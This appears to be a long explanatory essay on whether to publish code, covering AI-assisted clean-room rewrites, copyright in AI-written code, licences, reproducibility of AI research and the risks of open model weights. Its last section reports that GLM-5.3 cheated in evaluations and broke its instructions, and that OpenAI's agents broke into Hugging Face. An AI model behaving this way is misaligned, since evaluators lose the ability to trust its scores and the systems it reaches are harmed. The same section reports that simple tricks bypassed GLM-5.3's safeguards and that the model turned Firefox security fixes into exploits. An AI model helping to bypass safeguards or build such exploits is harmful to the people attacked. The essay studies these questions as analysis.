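The Python library chardet, which detects how a text file is encoded, is a harder case. For twenty years its licence had required anyone who distributed a modified version to share the changes on the same terms. In March 2026 its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, released a new version under the permissive MIT licence, after rewriting the library with an AI agent. According to Reed Smith's *Clean room coding in the age of AI*, Blanchard wrote a design document, started with an empty repository and told the agent not to look at the original code. The rewrite took about five days.

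Blanchard had kept the agent away from the files, but he had maintained the old code for over a decade. The library's original author, Mark Pilgrim, objected that this "ample exposure" made a clean-room defence implausible, as *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) recounts. The agent's underlying model, Claude, had also been exposed to chardet already. Public code may be in a model's training data, so starting in a new repository doesn't guarantee that the model wasn't trained on the original.

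Blanchard replied that JPlag, a program that detects copied code, had found at most 1.29% similarity between the new version and the previous one. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, tested whether a low score shows that a rewrite is independent of the original. They gave agents the code of six open source programs and had them rewrite each program, then repair the rewrite until it passed a set of tests or the agents could make no more progress.

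In 54 of the rewrites, the prompt asked for a new design from scratch. Of these, 42 scored below 25% similarity and six below 5%, although the agents had full access to the original. Scores could also differ widely when the same agent rewrote the same program with the same prompt. In seven of 18 combinations of agent and program, three identical runs produced scores both above and below 25%. Someone who wants a low score could rerun the agent until she gets one.

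The researchers also looked for telltale details from the original, such as distinctive text and the outside libraries it used. The rewrites kept about half of these, but programs the researchers had written independently for the same tasks often had as many. So neither a low score nor shared details can establish whether somebody copied. Records of how she wrote the program and what she and her tools had access to are better evidence.

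A tutorial changes this evidence, and the effect depends on whether it shows code. If the builder explains the design without showing code, her video gives competitors the functional description that the first team in a clean room would otherwise have to write. If she shows the code, a viewer who later sells a similar program will find it hard to claim never to have seen the original. Showing the code makes the program easier to copy, but it also gives the builder a stronger copyright case against a viewer who goes beyond her permission.

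### What courts have and have not decided

US courts have accepted clean-room rewriting by people, as well as some reverse engineering. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Google's reuse of Java's programming interfaces was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. According to Gregg and Koustenis, as of 8 April 2026 no court had decided whether an AI-assisted rewrite can count as a clean-room rewrite. They also reported that nobody had sued over Claw Code by then, and no suit has come to light since.

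If Anthropic sued and a court found that Claw Code had copied protected wording or structure, Jin could still argue fair use. Jenkins doubts that this defence would clearly succeed. Google was letting programmers use their existing skills on a new platform, whereas Claw Code could compete with Anthropic's subscriptions.

A later decision left much of this open. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western US, affirmed the dismissal of a suit by anonymous programmers who accused OpenAI and Microsoft of taking their code from public GitHub repositories. Fenwick's *Nothing to Remove* summarises the ruling as finding that GitHub's assistant Copilot creates new code. But according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the programmers had not given the court enough notice of an argument about the code that went into the AI. So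 the decision doesn't establish that anyone may give a competitor's code to an agent and ask for a new version.

AI companies can restrict rebuilding without waiting for the courts. Parreno (2026), in *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations*, reports that around 27 October users found a new instruction in Claude Code, "Don't build a recreation of a specific existing game". It applies even if the user renames the game. Developers complained that the rule had no exemption for commissioned work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*.

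The rule goes further than US copyright, which generally lets people write a new game with the same rules as an old one. It does little to help the builder of a voice agent, because it covers only games and a competitor can avoid it by using a different coding agent.

### Code that an AI wrote

A builder can rely on copyright only if her work qualifies for it. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in a picture made by his AI system, which he named as the sole author. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled against him in March 2025, holding that US copyright law requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, which left the ruling in place. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) notes that the Court could still take up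 the question in another case.

Few builders are in Thaler's position, because most would name themselves as authors. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, but the D.C. Circuit did not consider this argument in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) because he had not raised it with the Copyright Office. The court therefore did not decide who owns a program that a person made by directing an AI model.

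*Allen v. Perlmutter* is closer to how people write software with AI. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts in the image generator Midjourney to make a picture that won first place at the Colorado State Fair. He compares the AI to a camera. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture, arguing that copyright protects only what a human expressed, as Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* explains. A federal court in Colorado was still considering the case in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

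If the Copyright Office is right, a builder who only gives instructions, however many, may have no copyright in the code she gets back. She would still own the parts she wrote herself, and perhaps her creative selection and arrangement of the rest. If Allen wins, a builder who directs an agent closely would have a much better claim.

The Claude Code leak raised the same doubt about Anthropic's copyright. Boris Cherny, the lead engineer on Claude Code, had said that the tool wrote all his recent contributions to it. If that is true of most of the program, Anthropic might struggle to show enough human authorship to enforce its copyright. But Cherny and other engineers were directing the tool, so *Thaler* doesn't settle the matter. No court has tested Anthropic's takedown notice. Codex wrote much of Jin's Claw Code, so other people may also be free to copy it without following any licence.

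A small builder generally has to register her copyright before she can sue over an American work, and the Copyright Office expects her to disclose any substantial parts that an AI generated. A competitor can then argue that it copied only those parts. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that the human-author rule will have little practical effect. That may be right for programs that people edit heavily, but it is less reassuring for a builder who accepts nearly everything an agent writes.

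Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that businesses that use AI to write code have started to document their engineers' contributions and to rely more on trade secrets. A tutorial undermines trade secret protection because it gives the secrets away. It could help document the builder's contributions if it shows her choosing the structure and writing difficult parts by hand, but a video of her typing prompts and accepting the results would be good evidence against her claim to copyright.

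### Licences between open and closed

A builder can also publish the files and use a licence to forbid the uses that worry her most. Copyleft licences let people use, change and sell the code, but require them to share modified versions on the same terms. The GPL, the best-known example, applies this requirement when someone distributes a copy. The AGPL extends it to modified programs offered as online services.

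Source-available licences can forbid competition, and some become open source after a set time. Bike4Mind, which makes a workspace for using different AI models, adopted the Business Source License (BSL 1.1) in July 2026. Under the terms described in *Bring the Open Back to AI* (Bethke, 2026), anyone may read the code, run it and sell products built on it, but nobody may offer a hosted service that competes with Bike4Mind. Two years after its release, each version automatically moves to Apache-2.0, an open source licence that permits competing services. The standard BSL text allows a delay of up to four years.

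| Policy | Can outsiders read all the code? | Can a competitor host a paid copy? | Must it share its changes? | What changes later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT licence | yes | yes | no | nothing |
| AGPL | yes | yes | yes, with users of the service | nothing |
| Bike4Mind's licence | yes | not for the first two years | no | each release becomes open source |
| Tutorial with the files withheld | only what the video shows | no, but it can host a rebuilt version | no | nothing, unless the builder promises it |

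The fixed date avoids the problem with Handmade Hero, whose promised release depended on finishing the game. Bethke describes the change as irrevocable, so customers can count on it even if the company fails or changes its mind. Bike4Mind gives up fairly little. A competitor can eventually host an old version, but two-year-old software for AI agents will probably have lost much of its commercial value, and the newest releases stay protected.

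All these licences depend on copyright, so they share its weaknesses. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* argues that share-alike terms can't govern software that an AI can easily rewrite from a specification. That conclusion is too strong, because courts haven't yet decided whether such rewrites are lawful. Many people will also use the original files, since that is less work than maintaining a rewrite, and they will have to follow the licence.

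Licence terms like Bike4Mind's would let LetItDo's maker stop rivals from hosting a paid copy of each release for two years, though customers could still run the code themselves instead of paying. If the maker could accept the lost sales, it could publish the code on those terms alongside a tutorial.

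## What others lose when code is withheld

The third step of the argument for the tutorial was that a reproducible tutorial fulfils any duty a builder has to share her knowledge. Whether that is true depends on what other people need the code for. Scientists need it to check a result, users to find out what a program does with their data, and maintainers to repair a program that people rely on.

A builder doesn't necessarily owe something to all three groups. Scientists have no claim on LetItDo's code, because its maker never asked anyone to accept a research finding. But the agent handles WhatsApp messages, so its users have good reason to ask where those messages go.

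### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind released the code of AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape, in 2021. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and other molecules, including drugs. *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024 without the code. Researchers instead got pseudocode, an outline of a program's steps that a computer can't run, and a website where they could run ten non-commercial predictions a day, using only molecules from a fixed list.

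Pseudocode is a lot like a tutorial that explains the design without showing the code. Within a week, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues objected in a letter to the journal, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. Even then, they argued, scientists might be unable to validate the results fully because access to the original was so limited. Roland Dunbrack, who signed the letter, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. According to the trade magazine GEN, he told the editors that publishing without code would be a mistake, and they did not show him the revised paper before it came out. By the end of May, more than 1,000 scientists had signed the letter.

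*Nature*'s editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended publishing the AlphaFold 3 paper without code in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code, for example because of biosecurity, and then works with the authors on an alternative such as pseudocode. Biosecurity was a weak reason in this case. John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, reportedly said that DeepMind had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the added risk. Commercial interests seem to have mattered more. According to a *Nature* news report quoted by Human Progress, DeepMind first defended the website as a balance between giving researchers access and protecting those interests. DeepMind's spin-off Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to discover drugs.

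In an editorial, *Nature* argued that journals should work with companies because most research is now privately funded and never peer reviewed. That is a reasonable concern, since companies may not publish at all if they have to disclose everything. But Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist at Columbia University, called it a double standard to let companies withhold code when academics are expected to provide theirs. Wankowicz and colleagues accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but they thought DeepMind had disclosed enough for an announcement on its own website, not for a scientific paper.

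DeepMind soon promised to release AlphaFold 3 for academic use within six months, and did so on 11 November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could get the weights. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, noted that applicants had to submit a form and wait two or three days for approval.

Other groups had meanwhile been rebuilding AlphaFold 3. AlQuraishi's group started from the pseudocode and released its version, OpenFold3, in October 2025, more than 17 months after the paper. By then the group could also study DeepMind's code. Stephanie Wankowicz says in Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* that other teams' rebuilds had come close to the original but were not very precise. Woody Sherman, who chairs OpenFold's executive committee, blames settings and tricks that only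 AlphaFold 3's creators know. He says OpenFold3 also still differs from the original in some ways.

A rebuild can still be very useful to scientists. Companies may use OpenFold3 to develop drugs, while DeepMind's licence forbids that use of its own model. AlQuraishi's group had also rebuilt AlphaFold 2 in a form that people could retrain. They found that a version trained only on spiral-shaped pieces of protein could still roughly predict flat ones, which suggested that the method works well on shapes missing from its training data. A viewer who had rebuilt a model from a good tutorial could do this kind of research.

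### Google's breast cancer model

In 2020 researchers at Google Health reported in *Nature* that their AI system had outperformed radiologists in some tests of breast cancer screening. They did not release the training code, which they said depended heavily on Google's internal tools, but they thought their written description was detailed enough for others to build on.

Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, looked for six basic training settings, such as training length, for each of the system's three networks. Sixteen of these 18 settings applied. The paper describing the system left out eight of those 16 and was unclear about a ninth.

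Google's researchers thanked them and published the missing details, but kept the code private. They replied that most of the system was built on programs Google had already made public, and that much of the rest only moved data and managed Google's own computers. They also declined to release the trained model, saying that people might misuse an unregulated medical device, that the weights might reveal something about patients, and that medical technology has to pay for itself.

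A reproducible tutorial would not have had these gaps, because somebody would have tested it on an outsider first. But Haibe-Kains and colleagues also objected that small details in the code can have a large effect on how a model trains and how well it scores. This objection applies to any description, because the builder may not know which details mattered, and nobody else can compare the description with the code.

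### How often outsiders can check AI papers

Several groups have recently measured how many AI papers come with code and how often their results hold up. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify which papers from five leading conferences offered code and data. In *Position*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) also tried to download the code. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI agent to compare a random sample of papers with their code.

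Two other projects used agents to repeat results from the 2026 ICML conference. SAI, a company that checks research, audited the 168 papers the organisers had chosen for talks, according to 机器之心's Chinese-language article *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026). Hugging Face ran a 19-day event for volunteers, which Abid describes in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*.

| Project | Papers | Findings |
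|---|---|---|
| Coakley and colleagues | 52,328 experimental papers, 2014 to 2024 | 11% offered both code and data in 2014, and 64% did in 2024 |
| Hicsonmez and colleagues | 18,029 papers from 2025 | 47% had code that the researchers could download, and 20% had weights |
| Iversen and colleagues | 100 experimental papers from 2025 | 87% had code, but only 8% had code for every result the agent traced |
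| SAI | 168 papers from 2026 | 104 had public code; agents reproduced over 40% of the claims in 34 papers, and over 80% in eight |
| Hugging Face | 2,226 papers from 2026 | volunteers' agents confirmed at least one claim in 51%, and fully reproduced 12% |

Counts of code sharing don't agree well. Hicsonmez and colleagues found code for 49% of papers at NeurIPS 2025, compared with 87% in the sample by Iversen and colleagues. Iversen and colleagues left out theoretical papers, which explains some of the gap. Hicsonmez and colleagues also couldn't download 2,067 of the 5,066 links they identified as code, and some of those probably didn't lead to code. Their figures for 2025 show mostly small drops in code sharing across their five conferences and a slight rise at ICML, although they describe a marked decline at all five.

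SAI's results look worse than they are. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, stresses that failing to reproduce a paper is very different from finding fraud. Some code lacked important files or relied on software that had since changed, and four papers used models that are no longer online. Reports differ on whether SAI's results cover 92 or 105 papers, but on either count agents reproduced over 80% of the claims in fewer than one paper in ten. The median cost of fully reproducing a paper was about $8,900.

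Publishing code seems to help others repeat a study. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried to repeat 22 highly cited studies. They succeeded at least partly with six of the seven that shared code and data (86%), but with only five of the 15 that shared data alone (33%). To their surprise, the quality of the code's documentation made no difference, and even incomplete code was useful.

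Coakley and colleagues used these two rates to estimate how many papers from 2024 outsiders could reproduce. That year, 64% of papers offered code and data, and another 27% used open data but offered no code. The estimate is therefore 0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33%, or about 64%. The same calculation gives 28% for 2014. Both estimates depend on a sample of 22 papers, and SAI's audit suggests the 2024 estimate is too high.

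Gundersen and colleagues' finding counts against the tutorial, because a builder who publishes only a tutorial supplies the explanation but not the code. Some evidence also favours tutorials. Hicsonmez and colleagues point out that Edward Raff, working without the original code, succeeded with 64% of papers overall and 85% of those whose authors helped him. A good tutorial is a recording of that kind of help. But authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers, so their help may not explain the whole difference.

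### When a rebuild gives a different result

One advantage of rebuilding a system from a description is that it can expose bugs in the original code. If a bug improves the results, anyone who runs that code will get the same wrong answer, but someone who writes her own version probably won't repeat the bug. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* adds that if people can get a result only by using the original code, the paper may have failed to explain what made the method work. So a tutorial gives scientists a good way to test an idea.

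Problems arise when a rebuild gives a different result from the original. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes how a team at Hugging Face's event reported that one paper's result was incorrect. The organisers later withdrew the verdict because the team had mistakenly compared running times in different units.

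Nobody could have told from the mismatch alone whether the authors or the team had made a mistake, or whether the paper had left something out. A checker who has the original code can run both versions on the same input and compare them step by step until they diverge. A tutorial alone lets her look for her own mistakes but not the builder's. This problem is common. In Hugging Face's event, independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

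Some mistakes are visible only in the files. One paper in SAI's audit described its method as training 0.77% of a model's weights, but its authors had trained 6.31% in the version they released. A video tutorial would presumably have repeated the smaller figure, and a viewer who followed it would have built a different system from the one they tested.

### Cal.com and PHP

Cal.com, which makes software for scheduling meetings, published its code for five years but stopped in April 2026. Its co-founder Bailey Pumfleet explained in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* that finding a security flaw used to take a skilled person a lot of time, but that anyone can now have an AI model search a whole public codebase. He mentioned a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years until an AI model found it and wrote working attacks within hours.

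Rudra (2026), in *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software"*, replied that defenders can use the same tools. The developers of the operating system OpenBSD have since fixed the flaw Pumfleet mentioned, and a senior Linux maintainer seems to be using AI to find and fix bugs in Linux. Hiding the code leaves its flaws in place, with fewer people looking for them. Rudra also wondered whether AI was just a convenient excuse for closing the code.

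FOSS Force's *AI Pushes Cal.com to Shutter Open and Go Nonfree* argues that hiding the source won't work for long. It cites an AI model that read the machine code of a 1986 Apple IIe program, worked out what the programmer had intended and found a bug. This is a serious problem for companies whose customers install their programs, but less so for a service like Cal.com, because most of the program stays on the company's servers.

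Rudra's reply also needs qualifying, because Cal.com can still run AI tools on its own private code. When it closes the code, it loses only the help of outsiders who would have reported flaws, and it makes flaws harder for other outsiders to exploit. Whether closing the code is worthwhile depends on which group would find the flaws first.

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP, which is a useful test because its code is public. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts that news of the flaws leaked early and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers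 had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed* (2026) found no reports of mass attacks.

Pumfleet was right that people can use AI to find serious flaws in public code. But the people who reported the PHP flaws wanted them fixed, and they would have found it harder to examine the code if it had been private. Much of the danger came afterwards, when the owners of a vast number of websites each had to install the fixes. Cal.com can repair its own servers before it tells anyone about a flaw, so it faces less of this danger whether its code is open or closed. PHP is also a single case, and nobody knows how many flaws attackers have found in public code and kept secret.

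A builder who withholds her code for security reasons shouldn't publish a complete tutorial either. An attacker could give its transcript to an AI model and ask it to look for weaknesses in the design.

### Users and maintainers

Pumfleet writes that even before Cal.com closed its code, the version on its servers had diverged a lot from the public one, and the company had rewritten core systems, including those that handle logins and data. A customer who read the public code to find out how Cal.com treated her data could easily have been reading code that the company wasn't running.

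A tutorial is an even less reliable way to learn what an app does with users' data, because it shows the app as it was when the tutorial was recorded, and the builder can change it afterward. A skilled user can avoid this problem by building and using her own version from the tutorial, since she will know what that version does with her data. But she still won't know what the builder's app does, and most users can't build their own.

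Maintainers need the exact code and permission to change it. When Cal.com closed the source code of its main product, it released a version called Cal.diy under the permissive MIT licence. Volunteers maintain it without the company's support. It lacks the features for teams and organisations, and its documentation recommends it only for personal use. People who ran Cal.com on their own servers have lost a lot, but they can still repair and extend Cal.diy together.

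With only a tutorial, users couldn't maintain the software together, because a repair to one viewer's version might not work in another's, and only the builder could repair the original. LetItDo has to operate other companies' apps, so it could break when one of those apps is redesigned. If its maker had lost interest by then, customers would be left with a broken product, however good the tutorial was.

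### Showing the code to selected reviewers

A tutorial can satisfy people who want to learn a method or test it independently, but not people who need to examine or repair the builder's own system. The builder would serve some of these people better by showing her code to a few reviewers in confidence, as Dunbrack asked DeepMind to do.

Dong and colleagues tried reviewing private code at STAI-X 2026, a machine-learning conference. Researchers with 36 accepted papers put their code in private repositories and filled in a checklist of what it should reproduce. An AI agent examined the code and ran it where it could, and human reviewers decided which problems to raise. They raised 20, in ten of the papers. The researchers had to resolve these before the conference would publish their work. The reviewers eventually closed all 20, although they could not fully reproduce every result.

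Involving the authors prevented many false accusations. The agent failed to reproduce 85 of the 133 tables and figures it checked, but in 68 of those cases it found no reason to ask the authors for anything. For example, an experiment could take too long to run or use confidential data.

Hicsonmez and colleagues suggest a lighter check for authors who won't show their code even to reviewers. Authors would hand over their training logs, the system's outputs and the code that scores those outputs. Five experienced reviewers tried the scoring check, which took them about five minutes with a short program and up to an hour with a longer one. This would catch honest mistakes, but a dishonest author could forge the outputs.

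They also doubt that a company gains much by withholding a paper's code. If the paper is complete enough for others to rebuild the system, competitors are delayed only a little, and a less complete paper has little scientific value. A builder who withholds code but publishes a reproducible tutorial has accepted that competitors will be delayed only briefly.

Confidential review is better than a tutorial for checking a published result, because the reviewers can examine the code that produced it. *Nature* could have arranged this for AlphaFold 3 without giving the code to rival drug companies. Haibe-Kains and colleagues similarly proposed that when researchers can't publish medical data, they should at least let a few trained, independent investigators see the data and verify the analysis. But biologists also wanted to run AlphaFold 3 on thousands of molecules and adapt it to new problems,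 and confidential review would not have let them do that.

Most users would also get more from an independent auditor than from a tutorial. The auditor could inspect the program running on the company's servers and report where people's data goes. She would have to repeat the inspection whenever the program changed significantly, and users would have to trust her. An audit would not satisfy Richard Stallman, who thinks users should be able to study and change the program themselves.

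Letting maintainers only review the code does little for them, because they can't release a repaired version. A builder who wants to protect them without publishing the code now could leave a copy with a third party, with instructions to release it if she stops maintaining the product. Until then, she could still limit copying.

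## Why releasing weights differs from releasing code

Someone who has a large model's weights has the finished model and needs only computers to run it on, whereas someone who has only the training code still has to pay for the training, which cost more than $100 million for GPT-4.

Running a large model isn't free either. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Tunguz (2026). At one byte per weight, they would fill the memory of 35 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Hardly anyone has that many, but people can rent chips or pay a hosting company for each request, sometimes at a low price. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the cost of one long attempt to break into a simulated company network. At advertised prices, the attempt cost about $85 with the closed model Claude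 Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Publishing weights is also permanent, just like publishing code or a video. But a developer who finds a dangerous fault in published code can still release a fix, and honest users will install it. Someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to replace it with a safer version.

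A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can screen requests, ban users, improve the safeguards when somebody gets around them, and withdraw the model if these measures fail. AISI points out that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these options, because people can run private copies that nobody monitors. The model may still have been trained to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often remove that behavior with further training.

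Many legitimate users want weights for the same reasons. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines can keep patients' records in the building, and the developer can't change the model or retire it.

### Kimi K3 and the open letter

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release its weights at the end of the month. The model nearly matched the leading American ones, which alarmed Silicon Valley and set off a campaign to defend open weights, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes. The campaign's main document is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and dozens of other companies signed it first. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), and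 the list grew to more than 200 signatories.

OpenAI's signature was a surprise because two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the two companies as united on the other side.

The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They argued that open weights let a small business or university use advanced AI without training a model or paying the highest prices. Customers can adapt an open-weight model to their needs without depending on one supplier, and competition keeps the gains from ending up with a few companies. The signatories accepted that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

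Their best argument is about security. If attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability to find the same flaws first. Closed models can also be stolen or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and if everyone depends on a few models, one failure affects everyone. In one example that month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a Chinese open-weight model helped counter the attack, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp*. A defender may prefer such a model because a closed one might refuse requests that look like hacking, or because she doesn't want to send the details of a break-in to another company.

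Dario Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei thought this would achieve little, because legitimate American businesses are seldom the ones likely to misuse a model. He worried most about an authoritarian government having more powerful models than the US, which it could train in secret and never publish. So he wanted the US to keep advanced chips from China.

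Amodei's second worry was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he thought open weights could make this worse because nobody can withdraw them. He proposed mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, especially in biology, and wanted to use tests to find out.

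Neither side wanted a ban, and both accepted that a release is permanent. But testing open and closed models equally would burden open-weight developers more. If a test finds that a closed model is dangerous, its developer can add monitoring and still sell it, while the developer of an open-weight model may have to retrain it or keep the weights private. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible but warned that restricting access may favour large AI companies. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, had similarly objected that scrutiny of open models could turn into regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public protect the biggest companies instead.

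Everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Anthropic sells only closed models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the fear that cheap open models will destroy the profit margins of companies like Anthropic. OpenAI and Google also sell mostly closed models, so they had less to gain from signing, though both publish some weights. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Microsoft rents out the computers. Meta earns its money from advertising and benefits if AI is cheap. Moonshot and Z.ai sell access to the same models they give away.

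### How much harm a release adds

Amodei and the letter's signatories disagree partly about *marginal risk*, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat, including who would cause the harm and how.
2. Estimate how much of this harm people already cause without open models.
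3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

They applied this to several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that existing research was not enough to say how much risk open models added.

How much risk a release adds depends a lot on what people could do before it. Anyone could download GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and the stronger GLM-5.3 by September. GLM-5.3 may add only a little risk compared with GLM-5.2, and the model after that may add only a little more. A regulator who compares each release with the previous one could approve them all and still allow a large total increase in risk. It would be better to estimate the effects of both the single release and the whole series.

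The added risk also depends on who uses the model. mtslive's *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* compares GLM-5.2 with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model that is very good at hacking. Mythos would be much more dangerous than GLM-5.2 if an amateur used it. But it would give a smaller advantage to a hostile state, which might already employ hundreds of hacking experts.

### Cyberattacks

Criminals broke into companies' computers long before AI could help them. By June 2026 they could also buy malicious AI models, stolen access to closed models, and prompts for getting around safeguards. GLM-5.2 let them run their own model instead. But Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes an expert who thought much of the AI-made malware seen in real attacks wasn't very good, because most criminals lacked the skill to use AI well.

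Companies defend themselves by updating their software and watching their networks for intruders. In April, Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable model. The organisations found more than 10,000 flaws.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. The lab had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, and came just behind them at turning flaws into attacks.

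Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that the model could build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reported that it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious people could do, but added that defenders could use it too.

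Their result on safeguards is important for people who use GLM-5.3 through a service, but it matters less than it seems to because someone with the weights doesn't need a clever prompt to get around the safeguards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) noted of GLM-5.2 that people who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards however well it resists such prompts. If Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to refuse more firmly, that would have slowed casual attackers more than determined ones.

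Nathan Lambert, whose newsletter Interconnects had signed the open letter, gave the best-known argument against the alarm. In early October he wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability people had feared in Mythos, and that more than a month after the release of its weights there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April. He expected more break-ins in that case, but as a faster version of an existing trend. In an earlier post, summarised by 4o4-ai, he had argued that weights alone don't reproduce a model's real-world performance, because people still need computing power and the right tools.

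Later that month, researchers disclosed a wave of serious flaws, including the ones in PHP, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly kept to his view but said he was nervous about it. He admitted that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive period in which the whole industry has to change how it works with software. He still didn't think the disaster some people had predicted for an open Mythos had happened.

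Black October is poor evidence for either side. Researchers had found the PHP flaws with closed models from OpenAI and Google, so that case can't show what GLM-5.3 added. The lack of known attacks is also weak evidence, because attackers rarely announce which model they used, and a serious attack can take months to prepare or discover.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a controlled experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla publishes repairs to its Firefox browser before the new version reaches users, so an attacker can study a repair to learn about the flaw it fixes. The model GLM-5.3 did this for all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing power, and none of the companies offering the model blocked the work. Previously, an attacker would have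 needed considerable expertise or access to a leading closed model.

But the researchers had also spent more than $100,000 on preparation and early tests, and a similar sum trying unsuccessfully to break into Google's Chrome. They made no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall. Lambert pointed out that someone who had built the attack would still have to get people to visit a harmful website before it could do damage.

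Other tests have given mixed results on how much ability open models add. In July the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 hacking tasks, and it never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so an average of 20 times, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed some multi-stage attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model broke its instructions in separate evaluations, so testers have to check how a model got a high score.

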